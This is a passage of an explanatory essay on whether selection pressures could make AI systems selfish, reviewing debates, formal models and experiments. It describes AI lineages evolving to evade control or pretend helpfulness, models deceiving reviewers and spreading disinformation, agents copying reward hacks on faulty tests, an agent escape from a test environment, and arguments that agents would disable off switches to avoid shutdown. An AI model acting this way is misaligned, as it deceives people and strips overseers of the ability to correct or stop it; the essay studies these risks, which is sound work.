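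Boudry accepts that an AI bred for attention could do harm, and compares it to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. He objects only to calling such an AI selfish. He argues that the company's wish for profit fully explains the product, so calling the AI selfish is like accusing a poodle's genes of manipulating people into finding poodles cute.

This disagreement is partly about words. If an app spreads because it keeps people awake at night, it has a selfish trait in the evolutionary sense. Competition between companies can clearly favour such traits, even when people fully control copying. Boudry's description is more useful for deciding what to do, because it identifies a company that a government can regulate. An app's being addictive is also no reason to think it would defend itself or seek power over its makers. Selection would produce those behaviours only if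 it favoured systems that stay in existence against people's wishes.

### Antibiotics and imperfect control

Müller and colleagues argue that attempts to control AI could themselves create this kind of selection. An antibiotic kills vulnerable bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply, and pesticides have the same effect on pests. They argue that any imperfect control over AI will likewise favour the systems best able to get around it.

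To see how quickly this could happen, suppose a million copies of a self-copying program are loose on the internet, and one in a thousand has a trait that helps it hide. Defenders run a sweep that deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of those with the trait. The survivors multiply back to a million, and the defenders sweep again.

| Sweep | Hidden copies beforehand | Share of all copies deleted | Hidden copies afterwards |
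|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 99% | 5% |
| Second | 5% | 97% | 71% |
| Third | 71% | 64% | 99% |

The defenders' method hasn't changed, but by the third sweep it misses more than a third of the copies. Hidden copies take over the population faster when the method works better on ordinary ones.

The example works only if some copies can already hide, their descendants inherit this ability, and survivors can multiply between sweeps without anyone's permission. The last condition holds only in part when an AI company tests its models, because a model that passes doesn't multiply until the company decides to use it. The company may still select for evasion by accident. If it tries many versions, rejects those it catches lying and builds on the rest, it will keep the honest versions along with any that lied without getting caught. But unlike a doctor treating an infection, it can change its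 tests, examine a model's parameters, or abandon a whole lineage and train a new model from scratch.

Imperfect control doesn't always fail, even against something that evolves freely. In Quillette, Boudry illustrates how hard eradication is by pointing out that people have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox. But smallpox also shows that control doesn't have to be complete. Vaccination never reached everyone, but it reached enough people around each outbreak to stop the virus from spreading, and the virus didn't evolve a way past the vaccine in time. Selection for evasion matters only if an evasive variant appears before the population dies out. Strong control increases the advantage of any variant that can evade it, but also leaves fewer copies in which such a variant could arise.

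### Computer viruses and parasites

Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, either by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He also accepts the comparison with antibiotics, and thinks people would probably never eliminate such systems completely. But he doesn't think this would be the end of the world, because people already live with computer viruses, which also copy themselves. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, and defenders update their software in response. In a comment, Boudry calls this a natural experiment that has run since the 1980s without causing civilisation to collapse.

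Defenders have coped with software that spreads without permission, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show what would happen if such software evolved. As Boudry and Friederich themselves pointed out, most computer viruses never mutate. Those that do mostly change how they look to antivirus software, while real improvements come from the people who write new viruses. A feral AI might not need people to improve it. According to Open Forum, Müller and colleagues suggest that a language model could work out what abilities it needed to survive and copy itself, then find the code for them.

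The record of computer viruses is therefore better evidence about defence than about evolution. It shows that self-copying software doesn't automatically overwhelm everyone else, partly because defenders control most computers and can repair them, but it doesn't show that defenders would keep up with software that could study their methods. Boudry answers that they would have help from "docile" AI systems, which could hunt down the feral ones. That is plausible as long as the docile systems are reliable and at least as capable as the feral ones, so his reassurance about feral AI depends on domestication having worked.

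Boudry also points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all of their prey. One reason is that a parasite with no hosts left dies too. A feral AI might depend on people in a similar way while they run the power stations and repair the computers, but it would have less reason to spare them if machines took over that work. It might also be more like a competitor than a parasite, and competitors sometimes drive one another extinct. Boudry mentions that humans helped to eliminate many large animals at the end of the last ice age, but he argues that those animals had no clever allies, whereas people would have domesticated AI on their side.

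A reader of Boudry's essay adds that feral AI would differ from wild AI. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from dogs that people bred. Feral AI might also stay docile for a while, but how long would depend on whether docility made copying harder. Tail-wagging probably does a stray dog little harm, but obeying people who say "stop" would seriously handicap a program that people were trying to delete.

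### Caution and deception

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues said that uncertainty is a reason to act early. They cited the precautionary principle, which holds that governments shouldn't delay reasonable measures against serious or irreversible damage just because the science is incomplete. They argued that people should plan for the collapse of society because some experts think AI could cause it.

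Boudry objects that this principle ignores the harm that caution can do. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of rare blood clots, although the disease itself caused far more. But he is open to a narrower rule for catastrophes and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides agree on the most urgent measure. Müller and colleagues want to go further, and the HUN-REN statement calls for centralised human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". Developers probably could not keep publishing their most capable models under such a rule.

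Müller and colleagues also argue that an AI able to deceive people gains leverage over them, whether it learned to deceive in training or evolved to do so, and might use this leverage to gain further abilities, including copying itself. Boudry replies that a language model only appears to deceive. A moth's genes for wing mimicry become more common when the mimicry works, but whether a language model fools the person it is talking to has no effect on its future copies. When AI companies do catch their models deceiving people, they retrain them, which makes deception a disadvantage.

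This is a good reason not to treat every lie by a chatbot as a sign of evolved self-interest. It is less reassuring about the future, because companies can retrain a model only for the lies they detect. If a model's undetected lies led a company to keep using it, or to build its successor from it, deception would affect which models got copied. The lies could also do harm even if they had no such effect. Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition is making models better behaved, as shown by their rising scores on tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people want). Those scores would also rise if models were being selected for doing well on tests rather than for behaving well.

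### How to recognise an ecosystem

Some AI systems can already copy themselves. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which systems did so without being explicitly told to, and others in which systems made unauthorised copies by exploiting security weaknesses. They add that these abilities didn't come from evolution but could make uncontrolled evolution possible. A reader of *What Does AI Want?* points to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reader thinks this shows that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI is collapsing.

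The incident undermines any claim that developers always keep their systems contained. An AI that escapes and makes a thousand identical copies of itself is a security problem, possibly a serious one, but natural selection can't begin without heritable differences between the copies.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter in PNAS, propose that regulators check for the parts of this process directly. They want to replace the question of how capable a model is with "Can this system become a lineage?" They would assess five things:

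- whether the system can start new copies of itself without a person
- whether its memories, tools, code or instructions persist from one version to the next
- whether it can change them, for example by rewriting its own code
- what makes some versions more successful than others, such as test scores, sales or avoiding deletion
- what it can reach, such as web browsers, rented computers or robots

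Rana and Singh also suggest that developers record the ancestry of the parts of their most powerful agents, much as breeders keep pedigrees. Under their proposal, regulators would forbid agents from acquiring computing power or deploying themselves without supervision.

The list helps identify systems that could evolve, but a system can meet most of the criteria and still be domesticated. An AI office assistant might remember past work, write its own tools and use the internet, while its owner decides every month whether to keep paying for it. The best way to tell breeding from an ecosystem is to ask what determines which copies last.

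| System | What determines which copies last | Do copies inherit changes? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial AI model | Choices by developers and customers | Yes | Breeding |
| Published model that users modify | Choices by many separate users | Yes | Breeding by many people |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Tests that people chose | Yes | Breeding |
| Typical computer virus | Its own spread and people's defences | Rarely, unless someone rewrites it | Feral, but hardly evolving |
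| Tierra | Competition between the programs | Yes | Ecosystem inside one computer |

The first evidence of a move towards an ecosystem would be AI systems that keep running although nobody has chosen to run them. Investigators would then need to find that later copies differed from earlier ones, and that the differences helped them to last. For example, if two versions were equally useful to people but the one that was harder to delete became more common, selection would be favouring evasion. Investigators could also check whether an AI keeps finding computers to run on after people lose interest in it, as a feral AI would. A commercial AI model stops running when nobody pays for the computers, just as corn, which can hardly spread its seeds without farmers, would soon die out if they stopped planting it.

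## Models and experiments on selection among AI systems

Tyler Cowen complained that the argument that AI will be selfish had no formal model behind it. Two papers published in 2026 provide formal models, and researchers have begun running experiments in which language models compete for money, votes or a place in the next generation. These models and experiments are much simpler than the real AI industry, but they show more precisely which behaviour selection would favour, and under what conditions.

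### AIs that design their successors

Harris models a future in which AI systems write the programs that replace them. Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI might design a successor almost entirely unlike itself. Harris therefore represents evolution as a tree in which each program branches to the successors it might design, and each branch has a probability. Harris assumes that a lineage never returns to an earlier program, which is a reasonable simplification because the number of different programs that would fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits.

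In this model, people can't choose which successors a program proposes, but they decide how much computing power its descendants get, and that amount is the program's fitness. The model therefore describes a kind of domestication, except that the programs design their own successors.

A program's own fitness matters less in the long run than that of its descendants. Suppose program A earns 4 units of computing power for every unit it uses, but all its descendants only break even. Program B only breaks even, but all its descendants double their computing power in each generation. After one generation, A's lineage is four times the size of B's. After three generations they are equal, and after ten, B's lineage has 512 units while A's still has 4. Harris calls this long-run growth rate the lineage exponent. It is the geometric mean, across generations, of the average fitness of a program's descendants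 in each generation. It is 1 for A and 2 for B.

Similarly, in biology, a very fit virus can lose to a less fit one if most of its mutants fail and most of the other's do not.

When organisms copy themselves exactly, selection can only raise average fitness or leave it unchanged. Harris shows that this guarantee fails when programs design their successors, even if people keep giving computing power to the best programs. If every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, people have no better program to choose, and fitness can fall to zero.

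Real developers would go back to an older version. Harris models this by assuming that at least a fixed fraction of every program's successors are "locked" copies, which are identical to it and produce only more identical copies. Suppose a program triples its computing power in each generation and 10% of its successors are locked copies, while the rest and all their descendants only keep their computing power constant. Average fitness immediately drops from 3 to 1.2. But the locked copies keep tripling their computing power, so their share rises from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and then 90%, and average fitness recovers to 2.8.

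Harris proves that with locked copies, if fitness in the tree of programs has a maximum, average fitness approaches it. If there is no maximum, a new program can be so successful that it far outnumbers all the older locked copies even though most of its own successors are useless, and this can happen repeatedly.

High fitness is good for people only if they give computing power to the right programs. Suppose human reviewers give a program up to 10 units for being useful and up to 2 more for seeming more useful than it is. An honest program can get 10 units, and an equally useful but deceptive one can get 12. If the two kinds start equally common, deceptive programs are about 95 times as common as honest ones after 25 generations. Harris proves more generally that, with locked copies and a limit on fitness, usefulness and deception both approach their maximum if both raise fitness.

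The proof assumes that some programs can nearly reach both maximums at once. If deceiving reviewers took effort away from useful work, selection would favour whatever mixture earned the most, which might include little deception. Still, the result formalises the worry that a model's undetected lies could help it get copied.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on automated tests instead of human judgement. A program would then gain nothing by misleading people, though it might still cheat on the tests. Harris also warns that a population with excellent average fitness could include one program that causes a catastrophe. The model leaves out communication and conflict between lineages. It also doesn't allow developers to merge programs, which the K2 team did with its five specialists.

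### Helping people as insurance

Samuel Butler predicted the supremacy of machines in his 1863 essay *Darwin among the Machines*, but he also supposed that "the machines will treat us kindly" because they would depend on us. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT ask when natural selection would make this true.

AI systems' dependence on people isn't enough by itself to make selection favor helpful systems. If helpful systems make people richer, people can afford to run more AI of every kind. A lineage that never helped then benefits as much as one that did, without having put any resources into helping.

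Lo and Zhao find a way for the helpful lineage to gain an advantage. Copies of an AI model share the same parameters and often the same computers, so a single fault or power failure can stop all of them at once. Helping is a slight disadvantage in normal times, but it lets a lineage recover from such a failure if people restore only the copies that have been helpful.

The following numbers are an invented illustration of the model and don't come from Lo and Zhao. Let a be the share of a lineage's behaviour that helps people. In normal periods, which make up 80% of the total, the lineage multiplies by 2 − 0.5a, because helping uses resources that it could have spent on making copies. In the other 20%, a failure hits every copy and the lineage multiplies by 0.1 + 0.9a. The 0.1 is what it can restore by itself, and the rest is what people restore. Since growth multiplies from one period to the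 next, the lineage that does best in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

average log growth = 0.8 × ln(2 − 0.5a) + 0.2 × ln(0.1 + 0.9a)

| Share of helpful behaviour | Growth in a normal period | Growth in a failure | Size after ten periods with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.55 | 26.6 |
| 0.71 | 1.65 | 0.74 | 29.3 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 25.6 |

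Average log growth peaks when a is about 0.71. A lineage that never helps has the highest simple average growth over all periods, 1.62 compared with 1.46 for the best mixture, but each failure wipes out 90% of the lineage.

If people restore half the copies of each kind, regardless of how they behaved, every lineage multiplies by 0.55 in a failure, whatever its value of a. Helping still uses resources in normal periods but no longer brings any benefit, so the best value of a is 0.

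The illustration assumes that copies of the same model act independently, so some help while others don't. If all the copies made the same choice at the same time, mixing the two would offer no protection, and selection would favour a lineage that always made the same choice, which with these numbers would be to help.

### Conditions on targeting and autonomy

When people offer only restoration, Lo and Zhao give the best share of helpful behaviour as:

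best share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/(2s − 1)

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the best share is 0 or 1. The chance of a failure is p, and c is the fraction of its resources that a copy spends on helping. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. The lineage's ability to restore itself is hA, and people's ability to restore it is hH. In the illustration, p = 0.2, c = 0.25, s = 1, hA = 0.1 and hH = 0.9, so the best share is 0.8 − 0 − 0.089, or about 0.71.

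The first term is the value of the insurance, which is greatest when failures are common and helping takes few resources. The second term grows when people restore unhelpful copies by mistake, and the third grows when the lineage can recover by itself. Selection favours some helping only if the first term exceeds the sum of the other two.

This condition can be hard to meet. In Lo and Zhao's example, failures occur in 2% of periods and helping uses 10% of a copy's resources. Even if people target their help perfectly, at most 20% of behaviour would be helpful. If the lineage can't restore itself at all, people still have to target their help with more than about 86% accuracy for selection to favour any helping. If the lineage's own ability to recover is at least about a fifth of what people can offer, even perfect accuracy is not enough.

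People can also reward helpful systems in normal periods, for example by paying for more copies of them. If the extra reward for being helpful makes up for what a system loses by helping, selection favours helping all the time. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with accurate targeting of rewards in place of relatedness. That weakens Hendrycks's argument that AI won't evolve to help people because it isn't related to them. But the condition holds only as long as people can tell which systems are helpful and have something to give them.

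### How the incentive could disappear

Selection may undermine these conditions. A lineage could put resources into its own backup systems instead of helping people. In the illustration, helping uses a quarter of a copy's resources and provides 0.9 units of recovery, or 3.6 units of recovery per unit of resources. If backup systems provided more than 3.6, selection would favour a complete switch to them. The change would be abrupt because both uses of resources provide the same protection, so selection favours whichever provides more per unit.

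People's help could also run short. If engineers can restore only a limited number of copies after a failure, each copy's chance of being restored falls as the AI population grows. Helping then becomes less worthwhile, even if no lineage has become better at restoring itself.

People may also stop evaluating AI systems. Evaluation takes effort, but everyone benefits from the helpful AI that results, so people who leave the work to others do better than those who do it. Lo and Zhao model this as selection between careful and careless people over human generations, which is very slow. But a company that saves money by skipping its evaluations has the same incentive immediately.

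AI systems might keep helping people to some extent, but not enough for people to thrive. Lo and Zhao assume that unhelpful AI activity harms people more as AI becomes more common. In one set of simulations, people needed a helpful share of about 0.32 to keep thriving. Two runs began in the same state and differed only in when failures occurred. In one, five failures in the first human generation slowed the growth of AI. This gave the human population time to grow and offer more help, which made AI more helpful. The other run had only one failure. AI multiplied quickly, its helpfulness fell to zero, and the human population declined. People came out ahead within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs.

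In this model, AI that can't recover from failures at all without people can't drive them to extinction, because it declines along with them. This is the part of Butler's idea that holds up best. As Lo and Zhao stress, none of the figures is a forecast, since nobody knows the real values of most of the quantities.

### Penalties that favour pretence

Lo and Zhao also use the model to address Müller and colleagues' comparison between controlling AI and treating an infection with antibiotics. They suppose that people penalise AI systems they judge unhelpful by letting them make fewer copies. A lineage can accept the penalty, become truly helpful, pretend to be helpful, or copy itself somewhere that people don't control. In their example, real helpfulness reduces growth by 10%, pretence by 15% and escape by 20%. Evaluators misjudge honest systems 10% of the time, whether the systems are helpful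 or unhelpful, but never detect pretence.

| Penalty | Unhelpful | Helpful | Pretending | Escaped | Which grows fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Unhelpful |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Helpful |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Pretending |

Helpfulness wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty doesn't offset the disadvantage of helping. A stronger one hurts helpful systems that evaluators misjudge, while systems that pretend or escape avoid it.

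Severe penalties therefore cause trouble because evaluators make mistakes. If they were wrong only 5% of the time, the same formula would put no upper limit on the penalty. This result holds only if pretending to help takes more effort than really helping. If pretending took less, no penalty would make selection favour real help.

Even a well-chosen penalty has no lasting effect if people later lose control. Suppose people no longer favor helpful systems, and being fully helpful reduces how much a system is copied by 5% per training cycle. After 50 cycles, which could fit into a single human generation, the ratio of fully helpful systems to unhelpful ones would fall to about 8% of its starting value.

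### Twenty agents in a simulated market

Experiments can test whether selection changes the behaviour of actual language models. The clearest example so far is *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), which used populations of 20 agents that did arithmetic with five-digit numbers for money. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the written instructions a model receives before its task.

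Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid no fine, but paid 1 unit for every token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one. To make the new agent's prompt, they picked one of the five most profitable agents and asked Claude to rewrite its prompt "with variation". They ran each market ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

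| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Agents became accurate when errors cost them money. At 37% accuracy, an average agent loses 215 units a round and goes bankrupt in about five rounds. It needs 80% accuracy to break even. When only tokens cost money, agents gave short answers that were nearly always wrong.

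To show what rewriting does to the prompts without selection, the researchers ran a neutral control with no money, in which they removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. Accuracy still rose to 67%, though with only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant. Claude may tend to add advice such as working step by step when it rewrites a prompt, so some of the improvement in the first market may not come from selection. But selection explains why final accuracy was significantly higher in the first market than in the control, and why accuracy in the second market was far lower. It doesn't clearly explain the longer answers in the first market, which were not significantly longer than the control's.

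The collapse in accuracy is the most interesting result, because nothing in the second market rewarded wrong answers. Sonnet 4.6 does arithmetic better when it writes out its working, so agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. Some of the evolved prompts discouraged writing with lines such as "You are a silent calculator" or "Silence is mandatory". Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens was 0.82. Biologists would call accuracy and output length correlated traits, meaning that selection for one also changes the other. In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder.

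The agents couldn't have planned this, because they didn't know about the money, got no feedback and remembered nothing between rounds. Pilgrim and colleagues say the outcome resembles selfishness in Hendrycks's sense. That is fair if customers will pay for wrong answers. In the experiment, wrong answers earned as much as right ones, but a customer who checked the answers would soon stop paying. The experiment therefore supports a narrower warning, that selection for low cost can ruin quality where nobody checks it.

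### Competition that favours generosity

Competition can also make agents more generous. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a donation game. In each round the agents met in pairs, and one could give some of its resources to the other, who received twice the amount given. No pair met twice, so an agent couldn't return a favour directly. But donors could see how generous the recipient had been in its previous donation and could reward that generosity.

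After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. New agents replaced the rest and read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations. Unlike the agents in the arithmetic market, these were told to maximise their resources and that only the richer half would survive.

Cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, declined in all five with GPT-4o, and sometimes rose and then crashed with Gemini 1.5 Flash. A typical Claude agent in the first generation planned to begin by giving 40%, and one in the tenth planned to begin with 62%. For GPT-4o, the figure fell from 20% to 6%.

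Small differences at the start may also have mattered. In the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, the first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. In six generations of the most successful Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out. This happened in only two generations of the most successful GPT-4o run.

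Vallinder and Hughes had no neutral control like the one in the later arithmetic experiment, so they could not rule out that the models were inclined to write more or less generous strategies each time, whatever selection favoured. Developers have also replaced all three models, so the rankings are not evidence about current ones. The experiment is still an example of agents that competed for survival and, in some populations, did better by giving.

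### Training on the messages that win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for an audience. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winner. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each message.

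The trained models won more often. On social media, for example, the second version of Qwen won about 57.5% of contests against the original. Real people also chose the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. But the trained models misled people more often, even though their instructions told them to stay truthful. One claimed a watch case was silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

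El and Zou report a 188.6% rise in disinformation in one case, from 1.7% of posts to about 5%. The table shows the share of messages with each problem before and after the second kind of training.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist language in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
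| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The problem grew in nine of the ten comparisons. In the tenth, Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation, so gaining popularity doesn't always require more disinformation. With the first kind of training, Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no more often than before. Some of the change may therefore be a side effect of the training rather than something winning requires.

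This experiment selected among a single model's messages, not among models. The winning messages changed that model's parameters, much as in reinforcement learning, and no AI systems reproduced. The experiment is still relevant to commercial AI, because a company that trains on whatever sells best could produce the same effect without wanting it. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a related experiment in which agents bidding for contracts could rewrite their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts, but again each agent changed itself, and none died out or multiplied.

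### Cheating that spreads without selection

Bad behaviour can also spread through a group of AI agents that don't reproduce and that no one trains. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the measure of success. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit code that failed, or stop and report the faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test.

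Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see what their teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats did not reliably stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a teammate's cheat copied it. An honest agent's warning in the team chat worked better, but only if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the teammate's cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted in the record.

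Vaid also placed a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of whom could see the work of six neighbours. Where honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Cheating also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

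This is social learning, not natural selection among agents. The agents read their neighbours' work and imitated it. The experimenter didn't remove the honest agents or make extra copies of the cheats, and the models' parameters never changed. A developer therefore can't get rid of the behaviour by removing a bad lineage, which makes it harder to control. But the habit lasted only as long as the agents could see or remember the example, which makes control easier. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, exposure to the earlier cheat made little difference (39% cheated, compared with 32% without it).

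Social learning could lead to selection if developers built later systems from whatever work the check had accepted. A faulty automatic test accepted the cheats here, while the AI reviewer caught nearly all of them. This matters for Harris's suggestion that automated tests should decide which programs reproduce. Such tests may remove the reward for deceiving people, but they would favour programs that exploit flaws in the tests.

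### Why these results don't settle the question of dominance

None of these models and experiments reproduces the repeated contests between the same rivals that favoured a drive for dominance in animals. Harris's lineages never meet, and neither did the agents in the arithmetic market, which could only earn or lose money. El and Zou's models tried to win over an audience, and Vaid's agents cheated a test. In Lo and Zhao's model, unhelpful AI spends all its resources on copying itself. Lo and Zhao assume that this harms people, so their model can't show whether selection would produce AI that wants to control them.

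A version of the game of giving that let donors punish came closest to a struggle for resources and dominance. An agent could spend some of its own resources to destroy twice as much of another's. Agents running on Gemini 1.5 Flash did this in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer as a population. But a punisher took nothing for itself and never met its victim again, so it could not gain rank.

A more direct test would use language-model agents that meet repeatedly, can take computing power from one another, and leave more copies of themselves the more computing power they hold. It would need a neutral control, to separate the effects of selection from the model's existing tendencies, and a later stage in which taking from others no longer paid off. If the agents still tried to dominate one another then, selection would have produced something like a drive to dominate, rather than just a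 tactic that worked under the earlier rules.

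## Whether AI could seek power without an evolutionary struggle

Many people who doubt that AI will try to take over argue that natural selection gave some animals a wish to dominate others, and that AI systems will not have this wish because they did not go through natural selection. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and Zador wrote that intelligence does not produce a drive for domination "any more than horns do". They pointed out that female Asian elephants, which are very intelligent, live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, Pinker compared AI to jet planes, which fly better than eagles but will never seize our cattle. Elsewhere he complains that stories of AI takeover project "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

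Heylighen restated the argument in August 2026. An animal dies unless it keeps taking in food and energy, so natural selection gave it urges to find them. An AI system's operators supply its electricity, and if the supply fails, the system stops without trying to restore it. Its goals come from its users. Heylighen concludes that AI systems have no reason to want to enslave or exterminate people.

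But this conclusion doesn't follow. Natural selection also gave birds the ability to fly, but aircraft fly without having evolved. The argument also needs the premise that only natural selection can make a system seek power. In an essay about the paper by Boudry and Friederich, Boudry admits to having long assumed something close to this, that selfishness was unlikely to come from any other source.

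Without the extra premise, the argument still gives good reason not to expect AI to enjoy rank for its own sake, as animals may when they repeatedly compete for things that one animal can keep from the others. But an AI could take control of resources without caring about rank. It might need them for some other goal, it might imitate ambitious people in its training text, or its training might have rewarded high scores regardless of how it got them.

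### Power as a means to other goals

The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. Because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", the robot has a reason to stay switched on even if it has no fear of death. If there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 95% to 100%. A robot whose only goal is to deliver the coffee will therefore disable the switch, but one that also has the goal of obeying people might not.

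Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) turned this kind of reasoning into a general thesis called instrumental convergence. Some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving almost any final goal (a goal it has for its own sake), so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes survival, resources, better technology, greater intelligence and keeping one's present goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008 and called such tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading, since most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble without having a drive to do so.

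The tax example also shows why the thesis doesn't depend on an evolutionary struggle. Bostrom agrees with much of the reassuring argument. An alien that had evolved would probably care about food, injury and its offspring, but an artificial mind need not. Even if it wanted only to count grains of sand, though, it would need to keep running to count them. Survival might also mean something different for software, since a program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy as long as something with the same goal continues to exist.

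A system can protect itself without caring whether it survives, though some scientists deny that survival can be a means to an end in this way. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo says that a system could care about surviving only if it had something like a living body, which would fall apart without constant upkeep. That may be true of caring, but a chess program guards its king even though losing the king doesn't distress it. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues mention that in Atari games, avoiding death helps both an agent trying to finish the game and one that earns rewards only for curiosity.

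### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues looked for a mathematical proof to find out whether the worry about AI seeking power came only from imagining AI as human. In their model, an agent moves between a limited number of states, such as rooms in a building, and a reward function gives each state a number. The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning it always makes the moves that earn the most reward in the long run.

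Suppose an agent can switch itself off for good or enter either of two rooms and stay there forever. The three options have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, which can be assigned in six ways. Switching off has the highest reward in two of the six, so the agent avoids it in the other four. If there were 99 rooms, each with a different reward, switching off would be best in only one case in 100.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and measure it roughly like this:

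power of a state = best long-run reward available from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions

If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state gets 0.5 on average. An agent that can choose the better of two states averages 0.67, and one that can choose the best of nine averages 0.9. In this sense, an agent with more options has more power, and switching it off leaves it with one option.

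The theorem about shutdown covers every reward function in environments of this kind. If you shuffle a function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least half of the resulting functions make it optimal for a far-sighted agent to avoid shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises this share to at least three-quarters for one small environment. It adds that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

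These results are about optimal agents in simple worlds. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even very capable trained systems are rarely optimal, and that designers choose rewards deliberately, so some rewards are more likely than others. They suspect that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, but they haven't proved it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes how Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar later extended the results to goals that a system learns in training. They argue that whichever of the goals that fit its training a system learns, it is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But Turner has since argued that trained systems don't necessarily pursue the reward they were trained on, which is a reason for caution about applying any of these theorems to them.

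*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) shows that the result also depends on how one counts the states. Thorstad replaces the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large set of states in which the agent only counts sheep and from which it can never return. If there are 99 rooms and 901 Dreamland states, the highest reward is in Dreamland about 90% of the time. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would then go to Dreamland, and people could make AI safe just by telling it that Dreamland exists.

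Thorstad's objection seems right. One could reply that a sensible agent would see that all the Dreamland states are much the same and value them equally, but that assumes something about what the agent values, and the theorem was supposed to work without such assumptions. The objection means that we can't use the theorems to estimate how likely a real AI is to resist shutdown. It doesn't affect the coffee example, where we know the robot's only goal.

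### Whether useful means worth pursuing

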